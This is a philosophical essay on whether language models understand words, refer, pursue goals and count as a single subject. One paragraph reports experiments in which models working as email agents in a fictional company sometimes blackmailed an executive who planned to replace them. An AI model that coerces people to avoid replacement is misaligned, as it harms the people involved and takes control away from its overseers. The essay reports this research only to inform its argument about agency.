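Bender and Koller use the octopus story to predict that a system trained only on text will fail when it needs to know what the words refer to. They asked GPT-2 how to fend off a bear with sticks and got useless answers. Current models give sensible advice. Their training included a lot of text about bears, which the octopus never had, so their success doesn't show that they grasp what the word "bear" refers to. But defenders of the argument can no longer cite this failure as evidence, and have to say what else is missing.

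One candidate is reference, the link between a word and a thing. Cappelen and Dever think Bender and Koller ignore fifty years of philosophy on this subject. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to the logician Kurt Gödel while being wrong about almost everything Gödel did. The name refers to him because a chain of speakers connects its present use to the people who first named him. We can likewise refer to Plato even though we couldn't recognize him. If language models belong to such a chain through their training text, their words may refer in the same way.

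Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe several ways around this requirement. Steffen Koch argues that training takes the place of this intention, because it makes the model use names as the people in its training text did. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, partly because children can pass on names by mere repetition. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the chain but holds that a model's sentences can still be true or false because of what its designers intended. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what models produce means nothing, because literal meaning needs certain intentions that models can't plausibly have.

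Models can also introduce new names. If a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, no chain of earlier speakers links the names to those parts. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who otherwise treat models as cultural technologies, suggest that the model may have an intention in this case, if that best explains what it does.

Reference matters less than this debate suggests, because someone who has only overheard the word "quark" can use it to refer to quarks while understanding almost nothing about them. Understanding seems to depend more on what a speaker can do with a word. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning is its role in a web of other concepts, which would explain how "perpetual motion machine" can have a meaning although no such machines exist. Text contains a lot of information about these roles. But Millière and Buckner note that the original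 version of this theory also included links from the senses to concepts and from concepts to action, which a model trained only on text doesn't have in any simple form.

Developers can supply some of those links. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a robot model called RT-2 on text and images from the web, together with records of a robot arm's movements. When someone told it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur from several toys. Bender and Koller said the octopus would fail almost exactly this test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, object that a model's access to images is derivative, because the model receives ready-made encodings and doesn't explore the world by moving through it. They are right about a model that only processes photographs, but their objection applies less to a robot that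 also reaches for objects.

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They call symbols grounded when something outside the symbols gives them consistent values. A coding agent has a simple form of grounding. If it writes that a program will run and the program crashes, the prediction is wrong however people use the word "run". Ma and Narayanan think a system that only predicts text can imitate language very well without grounding, but must act and see the results before it can understand causes.

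Millière and Buckner report a stronger claim by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. On this view, meaning depends on whether training selected a model's internal states for getting facts about the world right, so a camera wouldn't help a system that never had to be right about what it saw. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't clearly select for this, since the text may be wrong, but later training that rewards accurate answers may.

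In a September 2026 interview with the magazine *Undark*, Bender said that people differ from machines in attaching meaning to words. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, says that the experts in the series never explain how people attach meaning, and suspects that they don't know. If so, nobody can yet check a model for the same process. We can check whether a model uses a word correctly in new situations, including ones where it has to act, and that kind of understanding is hard to separate from intelligence. Many people feel that Searle's room has no experience behind its words. Whether a system has such experience is a question about consciousness.

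### Can an oracle be intelligent?

Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors concede that current language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do. In the passages that commenters on Daily Nous quote, they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They say such a system "need not initiate goals to count as intelligent". They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but that we shouldn't confuse it with intelligence just because people have both.

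Will Conner, one of the commenters, finds this much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and adapt as it pursues them. Chen's group offers the oracle as an example of something that might be intelligent without goals of its own, but anyone who shares Conner's view will deny that its intelligence is *general*.

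The disagreement shrinks if we separate starting a task from pursuing one. A developer could have a timer prompt a model every hour with the words "Do whatever seems most useful." The model would then act without a user's request, but it would be no better at solving problems than before. So starting unprompted can't be much of a requirement for intelligence. But an oracle that had to prove a new theorem would need to pursue that goal by trying an approach, noticing that it was failing and choosing another. A system that couldn't do this would fail at many hard questions.

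Agents that work for hours do this on a larger scale. An agent told to fix a fault in a program may decide to reproduce the fault, then to write a smaller test, then to give up on its first explanation. It forms these goals itself, in a situation that is new to it, and drops them when they stop being useful, which is roughly what Conner asks for. Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people 16 hours, which is hard to explain unless it set its own goals in something like this way.

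Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. To have desires, a system must also reason with its goals and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents fall short because their designers set their overall goals. Ma and Narayanan regard the ability to create goals autonomously as a human property, and say that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could still be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

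Cappelen and Dever think that models have aims of their own. A heart's aim is to pump blood because evolution selected hearts that did, and a juicer's aim is to extract juice because someone designed it to. A trained network fits neither description, but training strengthened some of its weights and weakened others according to a standard of success. They argue that this can give it aims too, including telling the truth, because most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to do that.

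The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. Pretraining scores a network on how well it predicts text, so the network does better by reproducing a popular mistake than by correcting it. If selection creates aims, pretraining creates the aim of continuing text as people would. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could more plausibly create an aim at truth, though only about the things that someone checks.

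Another commenter on Daily Nous asked about reports of models that resisted or blackmailed their users. Someone replied that they knew of credulous journalism but not of any experiments, though Anthropic had published some in June 2025. In these experiments, models from several developers, working as email agents in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways to avoid being replaced, and the models may have been following a familiar kind of story. Still, the models chose blackmail themselves, and in some versions nobody had given them a goal that the replacement would threaten. This makes it harder to say that an agent only pursues what its user asked for.

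Chen and his co-authors treat the lack of a body much as they treat the lack of autonomy. They point to the alien who talks to us by radio and to Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. Conner replies that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions. He also thinks most critics care about bodies because bodies provide feedback from an environment.

If that is the reason, then a body is one source of feedback among several. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Cappelen and Dever quote as a critic, says intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but the reality could be simulated. His main complaint is that any environment is much richer than what language can express. Ma and Narayanan concede something similar. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies because a rich enough digital world would be so hard to build.

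Murray Shanahan writes that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless the believer can revise it in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever answer with the example of a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are large and red and one is small and blue. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When it was told that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. A sceptic can object that ChatGPT only took someone's word for this and couldn't look in the bag. That was a good objection to a chatbot, but an agent that can run a program or consult a database can check what people tell it on matters its tools cover.

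### One subject or thousands?

The philosopher Tim Crane, in his interview with Arnold, accepts the following summary of his argument. To have a mind, a thing must be an organism with a point of view, probably a single one. A model like Claude or ChatGPT may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once, agreeing with one and contradicting the next. If one person said all this, we would think they had suffered some kind of breakdown. A system built like this can't have a single perspective on the world, so it can't have a mind. And if "intelligent" is an evaluative word, as Crane holds, then a system without a mind does no thinking that we could evaluate as intelligent.

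The argument assumes that all the answers come from one candidate for a mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four things that David Chalmers considers as candidates for what we might be talking to. Other writers add a fifth, the character that a model plays.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty with calling it intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights, which every user shares | It does nothing until someone runs it, and conversations don't change it |
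| A hardware instance | The chips running the model at a given moment | It may handle many people's requests and only part of any one conversation |
| A virtual instance | A running copy of the model, possibly spread over several machines | It may also serve many unrelated conversations |
| A thread | The series of instances that handle one conversation, each receiving what came before | It usually ends when the conversation does |
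| A character | The person-like figure that seems to be speaking | One model can play both a genius and a fool |

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers, 2026) favours the thread. Chalmers compares the result to the TV series *Severance*, in which an operation gives office workers separate memories for work and home, so two people seem to share one body. If he is right, Crane's breakdown disappears, because two threads that contradict each other are like two people who disagree, and each can be reasonably consistent about what happened in its own conversation.

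According to Keeling and Street (2026), Jonathan Birch argues that several models may contribute to a single character even within one conversation, so no lasting thing with a mind corresponds to the character, which is only the user's projection. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies, drawing on Chalmers, that an Amazon shopping cart also depends on machines around the world, but is a real thing that keeps its contents and that people can use. The comparison shows that something can persist while its hardware changes, but not that it has a mind, because a shopping cart only has to hold a list.

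Rethink Priorities warns that chat windows encourage the mistake of treating a model as one coherent person, because they look like the ones we use to message friends. Shanahan suggests that a model plays a distribution of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. This makes a character's abilities poor evidence of the model's intelligence. For example, a model that can do fractions may play a child who can't, and nobody would then lower their estimate of the model.

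Dennett would have doubted that people are so different. In Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, he says that we each build a simplified model of other people as conscious agents, which he calls a "user illusion", and then apply it to ourselves by asking ourselves questions and seeing what we say. A person's single point of view would then be partly a construction too. But a person has one body and one lifelong memory to build it on, while most threads have a few pages of text.

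*The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent places to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. For intelligence, the choice depends on the question being asked. If a company replaces GPT-3 with a 2026 model halfway through a conversation, the thread keeps its memory but becomes much better at mathematics, so that ability belongs mainly to the weights. But when a model spends an hour working out the rules of a game, a new conversation with the same weights won't know them, so that learning belongs to the thread. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule for responding to any possible history, which best fits the model with its settings. The thread is a better fit for someone who defines intelligence by how fast a system learns from new experience.

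The number of subjects matters far more for ethics than for intelligence. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts the view that each thread has its own welfare with the view that only the underlying model does. A million conversations could therefore involve a million beings who can be harmed, or only one. Responsibility raises a similar problem, because a thread that makes a promise may no longer exist when the promise is due. But a million copies of a model that all give the same proof are no more intelligent than one copy, and a research team can solve a problem intelligently without having a single point of view. Crane could answer that every member of the team has a point of view, but he assumes, without proving it, that intelligence requires one somewhere in the system.

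### Who has to show that something is necessary?

Cappelen and Dever think that most of these arguments follow one pattern, which they call the Game of Lacks. A critic says that a model can't have some feature, such as understanding, because it lacks something that the feature requires. They allow themselves three kinds of reply:

- The missing thing isn't needed. The best evidence is an example of someone who has the feature without it, and people are so varied that there often is one.
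- It is needed, but the model has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form.
- The model clearly has the feature, so it must have whatever the feature requires.

The last one can be reasonable, though it sounds like cheating, depending on which side has the stronger evidence. If Smith has signed a confession to a shooting, and someone objects that the killer must have had a gun, we should conclude that Smith had a gun. But if the only evidence against him is a debt, and a careful search finds no gun, we should begin to doubt that he did it.

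Their charge is fair against many lists. Quattrociocchi and colleagues name seven fault lines between human and artificial judgement, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. On parsing, they compare how people take in a whole situation with how a model's software cuts text into tokens, which they note might split "therapist" into "the rapist". But the software cuts up the text before the network does anything. The matching step in a person is light striking the retina, which involves no grasp of the situation either. They also say that a model may miss the threat in a written transcript of "say that again and see what happens" because it can't hear the speaker's voice. But a person reading the transcript can't hear the voice either, and usually recognises the threat.

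They add that greater scale doesn't change the underlying computation. The arithmetic does stay the same, but it can carry out either a lookup or a general method, depending on the weights. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which.

Examples of intelligent people who each lack one capacity don't show that something could lack all of those capacities and still be intelligent. Hawking could hardly move, a dogmatic person may ignore evidence, and some employees only do what they are told, but each example involves someone with nearly everything else intact. Conner's complaint about the Hawking example is one version of this objection. Cappelen and Dever take their examples one at a time and don't answer it.

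Their third reply is that billions of real conversations, in which people find that ChatGPT understands them, are much stronger evidence than a few philosophers' reactions to a strange story about an octopus. They are right that the story is weak evidence. But many observers aren't much better than one if they all rely on the same cue, and fluent replies have misled people since ELIZA.

We can test more directly whether a missing feature matters by adding it and seeing what improves. A timer would let a model start its own tasks but wouldn't make it any better at them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when it was allowed to keep its reasoning from one request to the next and its long histories were condensed. An unbroken train of thought is part of what people mean by having a point of view, and the model was much worse at solving problems when its train of thought was broken, at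 least in those games.
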